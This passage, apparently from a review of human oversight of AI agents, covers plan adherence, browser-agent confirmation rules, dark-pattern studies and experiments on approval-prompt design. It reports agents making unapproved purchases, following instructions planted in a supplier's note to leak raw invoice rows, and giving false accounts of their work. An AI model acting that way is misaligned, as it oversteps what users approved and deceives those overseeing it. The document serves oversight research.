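| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on the software bugs. The WebArena figures are also uncertain, because they differ between the main text and the table.

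Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some of this drop is expected because longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent follows each step with probability *q*, it follows all *n* steps with probability *q*^*n*, so 90% per step gives 59% for five steps and 48% for seven. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld fit this pattern, with roughly 80% per step for both shorter and longer plans. The other two models did worse per step on the longer plans. Those plans may have been for harder tasks, and some agents may have reached the limit of 24 actions before they finished.

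It isn't always clear whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, which gives a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). The table therefore supports the conclusion that departures are common, but small differences between models mean little.

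Liu and colleagues instead measured how far an agent departs from its plan. Their score is the cube root of the product of three parts: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan. Suppose the plan is to read the code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, and the agent reads the code, fixes the bug and stops. It gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing, which gives about 0.63. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the same run fails. Neither measure is quite right for a person who has approved a plan, because both treat a skipped test and a skipped backup the same.

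*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) gives some support to the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that a plan loses influence as the work goes on. Mehta and Datta replayed the same sequence of actions to a model with and without the earlier exchange about the plan, and compared the model's internal states. With Llama-3.1-70B on ALFWorld, the difference was 4.1 times smaller before the second action than before the first. Once an agent has carried out the first step, its history already reflects the plan, so the original text has less to add. The smaller difference therefore doesn't mean that the model had lost the information in the plan. The effect may differ in newer models.

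Repeating the plan seems to help. When Liu and colleagues put it back into the prompt every five steps, agents departed from it less often and fixed more bugs. A tool could do the same with a plan the user has accepted.

### Forcing an agent to follow the plan

The September study also tried building the plan into the software that runs the agent. Instead of giving the agent the plan as advice, the software itself dispatched the steps. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 succeeded with each method:

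| Method | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as text only | 48% | 4% | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed plan | 56% | 5% | 37% | 37% |
| Plan revised after each step as needed | 63% | 5% | 40% | 39% |
| Subgoals assigned to separate workers | 84% | 4% | 44% | 54% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 92% | 6% | 40% | 58% |

A fixed plan is closest to what users may think they are getting when they accept a preview. It brought a modest gain on ALFWorld, almost none on Mind2Web and the software bugs, and a loss of ten percentage points on WebArena. The best results on ALFWorld and WebArena came from having the agent carry out several plans, each from a fresh start, and having a judging model choose among the results. This works in a simulated home but not for purchases or sent messages, because the agent can't undo the ones the judge rejects.

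Revising the plan as needed did slightly better than following a fixed plan on all four benchmarks. But an agent that revises its plan may replace the one the user approved as soon as it finishes the first step. Enforcing the approved plan would make the preview more accurate, but tool makers can't expect it to improve the work too.

A plan that looks complete and well ordered is also weak evidence that the task will succeed. A separate model rated ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan. The correlation between its ratings and success did not exceed 0.18 for any method. Most methods had average ratings above 2.4, however, so there were few obviously bad plans to tell apart, and a human expert might judge plans better than this model did.

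### What a plan predicts about the next action

An agent can still follow the next step in its plan very closely. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents two versions of a plan that differed only in what to look up first, such as which of two customer orders. Both sequences were allowed, and the plan stayed in the prompt throughout. The 160 tasks involved customer service for a shop and an airline, and everyday applications such as email and travel booking.

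In the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first and in 0.3% when it put B first, a difference of 90.6 percentage points. With no plan, the agent still chose A in 84.9% of runs, so the A-first plan mostly matched what it would have done anyway. Someone who tested that plan only by removing it would see a change of six points and might wrongly conclude that the agent had barely used it. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

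That default can depend on something as trivial as list order. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues reversed only the order of the records in the customer's account. Without a plan, Luna's rate of choosing A in the shop tasks fell from 96.7% to zero, apparently because the agent started at the top of the list. When a plan specified the first lookup, reversing the list made almost no difference for any of the three models.

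Explicit details are therefore more useful than vague steps to a person reviewing a plan. An agent given the step "Check the customer's orders" may pick whichever order comes first, while "Check the order from 3 May" will probably lead it to the right one. Naming the files in the clean-up would probably help in the same way, although the experiment tested lookups, not deletions.

This control over the first lookup did not reliably improve the final result, which also depends on later decisions. In 1,080 complete runs, plans changed success rates in the shop and airline tasks by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points compared with no plan, and each figure was too uncertain to tell whether plans helped or hurt.

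These results are compatible with the September study's low figures. They measured a single lookup soon after the instruction, while the September study required agents to follow every step of a plan. The studies also used different models. An agent that follows each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step plan in order only about 60% of the time. A preview is therefore probably most reliable for the first few actions, and a late step, such as uploading the result, needs its own check.

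### When leaving the plan is right

An agent writes its plan before doing the work, so it will sometimes learn that the plan was wrong. In one of the September study's ALFWorld runs, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. Its plan covered a tomato in the fridge and another on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then moved on to the countertop and took the tomato from there, which was a correct response to new information. But it then kept opening, closing and using the microwave and never reached the bin, which was a mistake.

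Liu and colleagues found similar cases in software work. The standard plan called for agents to write a test that reproduced the bug before fixing it. For some bugs, the agent wrote an incorrect test and then spent the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped that step and fixed the bug. GPT-5 mini often skipped the same step on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. However, some successes without a plan may have come from models that had seen the solutions in training.

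The plan still helped on average, and every model fixed fewer bugs without it. But an incomplete plan could be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to test the fix, GPT-5 mini's results got much worse. Users who delete steps from a plan run the same risk.

Whether a departure from the plan needs the user's approval depends on what it does. Suppose the developer has accepted a plan to delete six files, and the tests fail after the third deletion. If the agent restores the file and reports the problem, it has done less than the developer allowed, and little can go wrong. If it finds a seventh unused file and deletes that too, the deletion fits the plan's purpose, but the developer didn't approve it and may have had a reason to keep the file, as with `export.py`.

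When a plan fails or needs to change, existing tools mostly leave it to the user to respond. Cursor advises people who get the wrong result to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, instead of correcting the agent through further messages. This works for code but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. A Claude Code user can return to plan mode at any time. In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent and change the remaining steps, and the agent can ask about a substitute if a product is no longer available. JetBrains' agent Junie updates its plan when requirements change in the same session.

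An updated plan is more accurate, but the user may not have agreed to the update. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) proposes a scoring system that can give an agent full marks for adherence if it follows a revised plan exactly and the revision was necessary. This is a fair measure of whether an agent follows its own plan, but not of whether it did what the user accepted. To check that, the tool would have to keep the accepted version, compare later versions with it, and stop when a revision adds a deletion, purchase or message that the user has not seen.

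## Four ways of supervising an agent that uses a web browser

A browser agent works on websites built for people. It reads a page from a screenshot or from its code, then clicks, scrolls or types. A coding tool can check a command such as `rm` against a list of risky ones, but on a website the click that places an order looks much like the click that enlarges a photo. The agent's model therefore usually has to recognise when to stop and ask the user.

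People can supervise such an agent in four main ways:

| Method | What the agent does | What the user sees | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Everything after the plan | The intended steps | Accepts or changes them at the start |
| Confirmation | Everything up to a consequential action | The proposed purchase, message or deletion | Approves or refuses it |
| Watching | Everything | Each page and click as it happens | Steps in if something looks wrong |
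| Takeover | Everything except a sensitive step | The website itself | Does that step by hand |

Products combine these methods. Magentic-UI, with its editable plan and action guards, offers all four. OpenAI's products have relied mainly on the last three and have come to depend less on users watching the agent.

### What makes ChatGPT's browser stop

ChatGPT can work in a "cloud browser", which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as making a payment or confirming a booking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists more specific actions for browser tasks: sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages.

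ChatGPT has a stricter rule for sensitive information. It explains what it will send, where and why, and asks for the user's approval immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Text on a website does not count as the user's approval.

ChatGPT needs separate permission to visit websites, and by default it asks before using a new one. Users can instead let it review the address and ask only about sites that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Allowing a site doesn't turn off confirmations for purchases and other consequential actions there. These site permissions give users more control than the older agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking when Michael and Roesner tested it.

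These rules cover OpenAI's own products. Developers who build a browser agent with OpenAI's programming tools supply the code that performs the actions and run the session in their own application, so their users depend on them for much of this protection. In a preview feature from Microsoft, whoever sets up a computer-using agent names a person for it to contact when it needs confirmation or more information. That person may not have assigned the task and, like the new colleague in the repository clean-up, may lack the background to judge the request.

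### What has changed since Operator

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. According to *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI trained it to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. For passwords and payment details, Operator asked the user to take over the browser, and it took no screenshots while they typed. It declined some tasks, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications.

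The confirmation rule did not always work. In February 2025, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. This appears to be the unconfirmed purchase that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since also withdrawn. Like Operator, ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*). In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent paused on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). Willison objected in October 2025 that the main defence against malicious web pages seemed to be the user carefully watching everything the agent did.

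The cloud browser requires much less supervision. It keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI still tells users to check screenshots and stop the task if something goes wrong, which they cannot do while their devices are off. If the model fails to identify an action as consequential, it may therefore carry it out while no one is watching.

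Until August 2026, the cloud browser would not sign in to any site, Notebookcheck reported. Now it pauses at a login page and shows the user a secure form, after a separate model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The password goes straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model never receives it, but this does not limit what the agent does once it is signed in. The user also stays signed in until the session expires, so a later task can start inside a sensitive account without the user returning to log in, as was previously necessary.

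Users can still take over in principle, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the cloud browser sometimes prompted for a manual takeover while its interface was frozen. A takeover that fails in the middle of a booking is worse than having no takeover feature, because the agent has stopped to let a person continue and the person can't.

This is how the makers intend supervision to work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of agent documentation, distinguishes between controls that are documented, controls that researchers have observed in action, and controls that change an outcome. In the egg purchase, the control was documented but not observed in action. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which collected 400 browsing sessions with over 4,200 actions by people and agents, describes agents as often passing critical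 decision points without stopping, or asking for unnecessary confirmations.

### Fewer problems or better supervisors

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. It defines a strategy by how it divides the work between person and agent (its delegation structure) and by how engaged the person is. In the table above, watching and confirming leave the same work to the agent but require different amounts of engagement, while a takeover moves part of the work back to the user. The paper's four strategies don't match the table's four rows, since more than one strategy used a plan.

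Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. These strategies had a smaller and less reliable effect on how well people stopped the problematic actions they could see.

A made-up example shows why the two effects need separate measurements. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 20 of every 100 tasks, and the user stops 30% of them. Fourteen get through. If a plan halves the number of problematic actions to ten and the user still stops 30%, seven get through. The harm has halved, though the user is no better at supervising. To achieve the same result without a plan, the user would have to stop 65% of the original twenty. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks with a problematic action and *c* is the share of those actions that the user stops, the share that gets through is

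*p* × (1 − *c*)

A lower *p* is a benefit, and may be all that matters for everyday tasks. It is less reassuring for an unusual task or a hostile website, where *p* may rise again and the user still misses seven in ten. The user could even miss a larger share, as baggage screeners do when threats become rare.

The rarity of problematic actions also makes the strategies harder to compare. Researchers can measure correction only when a problematic action occurs, so the strategy that prevents the most gives them the fewest cases. With 48 people spread over live websites, which don't present everyone with the same difficulties, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in correction. The finding is a good reason not to assume that plans make people better supervisors, but it doesn't rule out that they can.

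It is also unclear why agents misbehaved less with a plan. People may have removed risky steps before the agent started, which would be more encouraging than the 248-person experiment, where editing plans did not improve average results. Or the plan may have guided the agent whether or not anyone looked at it, much as plans steered the first lookup in the tests by Li and colleagues. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a group whose agent writes a plan and follows it without showing it to anyone. If that group had equally few problems, the user's approval would have contributed little.

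Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. The strategies differed most clearly in how much participants trusted them, and those differences depended on the context. A designer can't simply choose the strategy people trust most, because that trust may be misplaced, as it often was in the 248-person experiment.

Chen and colleagues also found that, to intervene, people needed the right controls and had to recognise, while the agent was running, that a risky moment called for their judgment. Someone with a pause button and a clear view of the screen will still let the agent continue if a dangerous click looks like any other.

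### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites deliberately make that moment hard to recognise. They tick a consent box in advance, slip an extra item into the shopping basket or make an optional account look compulsory. Researchers call such designs dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents fall for them and whether a human supervisor helps. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites for 16 tasks, each with one manipulative design.

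Six agents first did the tasks alone. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Other agents sometimes noticed a manipulation and ignored it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 remarked that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Claude also saw a duplicate item in the basket but went on to the checkout. These models are old now, but their behaviour shows that an agent can notice a problem without asking the user about it.

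Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. They did not know that the study was about manipulation. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator, with its text on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. The study counted letting the video play as approval and skipping it as an objection.

These are the average shares of people who avoided the manipulation, grouped by what Operator had done when it worked alone:

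| Designs | Person working alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

Supervised runs were safer overall. The improvement was largest for the pre-ticked box, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided as supervisors. For a confusingly worded question about data sharing, the proportion rose from 45% to 82%. Supervision helped in ten of the 16 tasks according to Tang and colleagues' own figures, although they report 14. In four tasks everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in two the supervisors did worse. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so the results for single designs are rough.

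The split between the rows resembles Chen and colleagues' result. If the recordings matched Operator's earlier runs, the supervisors had almost nothing to correct in the 11 easier tasks. Where the decision was left to them, just over half avoided the manipulation. Only a quarter avoided creating an unnecessary account, and a third found information that the site had disguised. Many people regarded compulsory registration as normal, so asking them about it would not have alerted them.

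Supervisors did better than people working alone on the five harder designs, partly because they were quick to give up. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task avoids a manipulation without the person having to spot it, but leaves the task undone. A supervisor loses nothing by skipping a video, whereas a person who wants the product has a reason to carry on, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often supervisors ended a task that was going well. Supervisors also couldn't untick a box and let the agent continue, so the study measured their willingness to object more than their ability to fix problems.

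### What people missed while watching

Watching an agent took more effort than one might expect. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between Operator's text and the browser, often missing an action because the page had already changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked whether that was correct. People were not examining the website while they worked out what the agent meant.

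They also tended to look only where the agent looked. Some looked at the product it selected and ignored the claims attached to the others. Two inspected only the tab it had opened. A participant who had accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags later went back to the site, thought the bags might be smaller, and said they would not have chosen them. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

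When asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, people answered no in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to narrowed attention, but with 176 tasks in each condition, it could well be chance. The route Operator took may also have kept some of the manipulative material off the screen, leaving less to notice.

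People paid more attention when the agent explicitly asked them something. They almost always examined its action before confirming it, for instance when it was about to place an order. They complained about the decisions it made without asking them. Operator requested approval for the order, for example, but chose among several reasonable products by itself. Participants were happy to let it fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make the choices that involved their own taste or money. One suggested that it present the top three options, let the user decide and then confirm.

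### What a confirmation at the last step can repair

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy rubbish bags. The agent picks a shop, compares a few products, creates an account, chooses a delivery option and fills the basket. Then it asks for permission to place the order. A single approval covers all of those decisions, although the user has seen only the result.

The moment before an order goes through is still the most valuable place for a single prompt. Refusing then stops the payment, whether the mistake came from a misunderstanding, a manipulative page or an instruction hidden in a website. The prompt also works well for errors visible on the final screen. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, the price and the proposed action. These checks can catch a wrong address, a doubled quantity or a surprising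 fee. When Tang and colleagues' participants shopped by themselves, 70% dealt with an item that the site had added to the basket, because the basket visibly differed from what they had set out to buy.

When a better product never reaches the final confirmation screen, the user has no reason to think of it. The order can match the request in every detail and still be a poor choice. To discover that, the user would have to repeat the search they delegated to the agent, because the confirmation shows only the product the agent chose.

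Declining an action also does not undo the agent's earlier ones. If the agent created an account before checkout, the shop keeps the name and email address even if the user declines the order. A consent box that the agent submitted earlier also stays submitted. OpenAI's rule about asking immediately before sharing personal information is meant to catch such steps as they occur, but it depends on both the model and the user treating an ordinary registration form as a disclosure. In Tang and colleagues' study, three-quarters of the supervisors did not avoid the needless registration.

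Messages are easier to review in one respect, because the approval request can show the whole text. A user can judge the tone, the recipient and most of the claims in a few seconds, but not what the agent put in an attachment at an earlier step, such as the raw invoice rows in `report.csv`.

A late refusal also wastes work. If the agent chose the wrong airport at the start of a flight search, it has to redo everything it did afterwards. A user who has already waited twenty minutes may settle for an acceptable flight instead of sending the agent back, and the confirmation will then look like a free choice even though the delay influenced it.

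Asking the user earlier avoids some of these problems. In Atlas, users could write standing instructions for the agent that included their own approval checkpoints, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. For example, a user could require the agent to show three products before putting one in the basket. The user would then be asked while the alternatives were still available, and would only have to state a preference, which most people find easier than spotting errors. However, users have to know in advance which choices they will care about. Someone may not realise that they care about the size of rubbish bags until the wrong ones arrive.

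## What an approval request should show

Most deployed approval requests show the agent's next action but little about its effects or the steps that led to it. In one experiment, reviewers approved far fewer harmful actions when they also saw the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps, but each decision took them about twice as long.

### What current prompts display

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of them can stop and ask the user to approve an action. The review describes six kinds of display, listed here with what each leaves the user to work out:

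| Display | Example | What the user still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question, such as "Allow this action?" | Manus, a general-purpose agent | Almost everything |
| The command | Claude Code | What the command will change |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider access | Whether the explanation is right |
| A file comparison | Claude Code, for edits | Whether the change affects anything else |
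| A plan | Devin, a coding agent | What exactly each step will do |
| A summary that expands | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Which details to open |

The most detailed displays accompany the less common decisions, such as edits and whole plans. The most common prompt is a raw command on a single line. Wang and colleagues conclude that this prompt also contains the least information, though by their own account a bare question contains even less.

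A request to edit a file contains the new text, so the software can show the change before it happens, but a command contains only an instruction, and its effect depends on the files and programs it uses.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement with `sed -i` and searched the file for both words. A file comparison would have made it obvious that all of this changed one word. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit other files too.

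Even a short, familiar command can be ambiguous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one, the command deletes temporary build files, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. What the command deletes depends on a file called the Makefile, which the prompt doesn't show. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read that file, or the software has to run the command in a copy of the project and record what changes.

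According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E at some Claude Code prompts shows an explanation of the command and its risk without running the command. Few people may use this option, judging by how rarely Chrome users asked for help with SSL warnings.

### A harmless step in a forbidden workflow

Even a full account of what a command does is sometimes not enough. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user allowed only summary totals to go to the auditor. After reading planted instructions in a supplier's note, the agent copied raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The request "send `report.csv` to the auditor" is accurate, and both the tool and the recipient are permitted, but the transfer is forbidden because the file contains those rows.

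Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the request itself. Highlighting the recipient would help reviewers catch that local violation, but not a cumulative one.

They designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. For the invoice request, it displays:

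- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient
- a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- links to the recorded steps behind that statement, with any gaps in the record marked

The screen does not tell the reviewer that the transfer breaks the rule. The reviewer has to compare the statement with the restriction.

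The statement comes from software that records the agent's tool calls and their effects, ignoring the agent's own description of its work. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software assigns to it the sources of everything the agent used to make it. If the agent makes file *z* from inputs *x* and *y*, then

sources(*z*) ⊇ sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

The symbol ⊇ means that *z* has at least the sources on the right. The raw invoice rows therefore remain among the sources of `report.csv` even if the agent first copies them through two temporary files. A legitimate summary also derives from those rows, so the software has to account for both how the agent made the file and what it used.

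### Four versions of the same request

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant ones.

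After two practice decisions, each person approved or denied 12 requests, six of them harmful. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. That gave 960 decisions in total:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
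| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Added information accounts for 22.5 of those points and better organisation for 8.3. Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error for the 22.5 points, but by a rough calculation it is 12 to 15 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain that reduction.

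The benefit of organisation is much less certain. After adjustment for the subject, the length of the workflow and the order of the requests, harmful approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision, though the interval for this saving only just excludes zero.

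The ledger made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. Even for local violations, where the evidence was in the request itself, people approved seven of 40 requests with the ledger and ten of 40 with the log.

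The experiment also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test on 120 violations, the software detected 107, missed seven and reported missing evidence for the other six. When part of the record was unavailable, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. A reviewer who sees a reassuring but incomplete statement may check less than one who sees no statement. Hossain and colleagues say a future study should test this with deliberately wrong summaries.

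### Better judgment or more refusals

The richer screens raised people's catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8%, but they also raised the false-rejection rate, the share of harmless requests people refused, from 8.3% to 14.2%. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgment.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, can separate the two. It assumes that each request gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, that harmful requests produce more of it on average, and that the reviewer refuses anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also rejects more harmless ones. The reviewer's ability to tell them apart is the distance between the two averages:

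*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who refuses at random has a *d*′ of zero. In the experiment, *d*′ was 1.26 for the short description and 1.77 for the ledger. If people who saw the short description had been suspicious enough to refuse 14.2% of harmless requests, as the ledger group did, they would have caught only about 57% of the harmful ones, according to the model. Greater suspicion thus explains about 12 points of the 31-point improvement, and better judgment explains about 19.

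### Why people miss more when harmful requests are rare

Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, but the share in everyday use is probably far lower. If it is 1%, and reviewers using the ledger make errors at the same rates as in the experiment, then out of 1,000 requests they would catch seven or eight of the ten harmful ones but also refuse about 140 harmless ones. Only 5% of their refusals would be correct, compared with 84% in the experiment.

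A person whose refusals keep proving unnecessary will probably start to refuse less. Airport screeners similarly become less willing to report a threat when threats are rare. They raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats, even if they can still tell threats from harmless items as well as before.

The model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Claude Code users refused 7% of permission requests by Anthropic's earlier figure and 3% by its August 2026 figure. If the participants had raised their thresholds until they refused 3% of harmless requests, with *d*′ unchanged, their catch rates would have been:

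| Screen | *d*′ | Catch rate in the experiment | Predicted catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 45.0% | 27% |
| Exact action | 1.45 | 56.7% | 33% |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 1.60 | 67.5% | 39% |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 75.8% | 46% |

These predictions may be optimistic. A reviewer who also reads less of each request, as screeners look at less of each image, would have a lower *d*′. In Anthropic's test, each tester saw one dangerous command, and only 13.6% caught it. But the model suggests that better information would still help when harmful requests are rare.

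Refusing harmless requests can be worthwhile. If a harmful action would do a hundred times as much harm as wrongly refusing a harmless one, it is worth refusing 19 harmless requests to stop one harmful one. But reviewers experience the 19 delays and never see the harm they prevented, which encourages them to approve.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

Better organisation can also give people unjustified confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies tested Magentic-UI's record of what the agent had done rather than approval requests, but in both cases reviewers have to find a mistake in an account of the agent's work.

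The first study used the ordinary record of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it guessed, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

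The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this ranking is tentative. When explaining why they had accepted wrong answers, many people said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The well-organised plans in the 248-person experiment had also looked reasonable to people who missed their flaws.

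For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
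| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgments were both about answers that were right. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display. With so few participants, even the time saved could be due to chance.

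The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it had not. Agents' accounts are often unreliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the harmful cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%.

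In the ledger experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger took its facts from an independent record and left the verdict to the reviewer, which may explain why the two studies' results differed. But the tasks also differed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let people use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the effect of the display.

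### What to include and what it costs

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists five questions to ask before approving an unfamiliar command:

- Which files, account or computer does it affect?
- Does it name its targets, or use a wildcard such as `*.tmp` that could match many files?
- Can the user reverse it?
- Could its output reveal a password or access key?
- Could the agent get the same information without changing anything?

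These are good questions, but few people will work through five of them at every prompt. Software can answer some of them itself, for example by listing the files that a wildcard matches. In the repository clean-up, a request to delete the six files might contain:

| Part of the request | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact targets | The six file names, including `export.py` | A few more seconds of reading |
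| The user's instruction | "Remove unused code and make sure the tests still pass" | One more line |
| The effect | Six files disappear from the project | The software has to work out the effect |
| The relevant history | The agent searched this repository for references and found none | The software needs a reliable record |
| What the agent did not check | Scheduled jobs and other machines | More refusals of harmless requests |
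| Whether it is reversible | Version control has copies of all six | The software has to check each file |

Showing exact details seems to be the improvement that adds the least work for reviewers. In the ledger experiment, it cut harmful approvals by 11.7 percentage points and added about seven seconds per decision. Showing the instruction and log together cut them by 10.8 points, but added 15 seconds and increased workload much more. The experiment doesn't show how much of that reduction came from the instruction alone, which is far shorter than a log.

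The most useful part for the developer would probably be what the agent did not check. Without it, the request appears to confirm that nobody uses `export.py`. Seeing "scheduled jobs" there would remind the developer of the nightly job. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies praised the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But people would soon skip a long list of remote possibilities, so the software would have to select the few that could change the decision.

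Practitioners' answers support showing the scope of an action, how it relates to the task and whether it can be undone. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 81% were more likely to grant access with clear limits, and 67% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee relied on backups and version control so they could recover from an agent's mistakes. These answers show what people want to know, but no experiment covered here tested whether telling people that an action is reversible improves their decisions. A wrong statement could even make them careless.

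An approval request should state the consequence first, because a reviewer may stop reading early. For example, "this sends raw invoice rows to the auditor" should appear above the command and the log. The facts should come from the recorded action, not from the agent's summary of it. If the agent changes the file or recipient after approval, the software should require a new approval.

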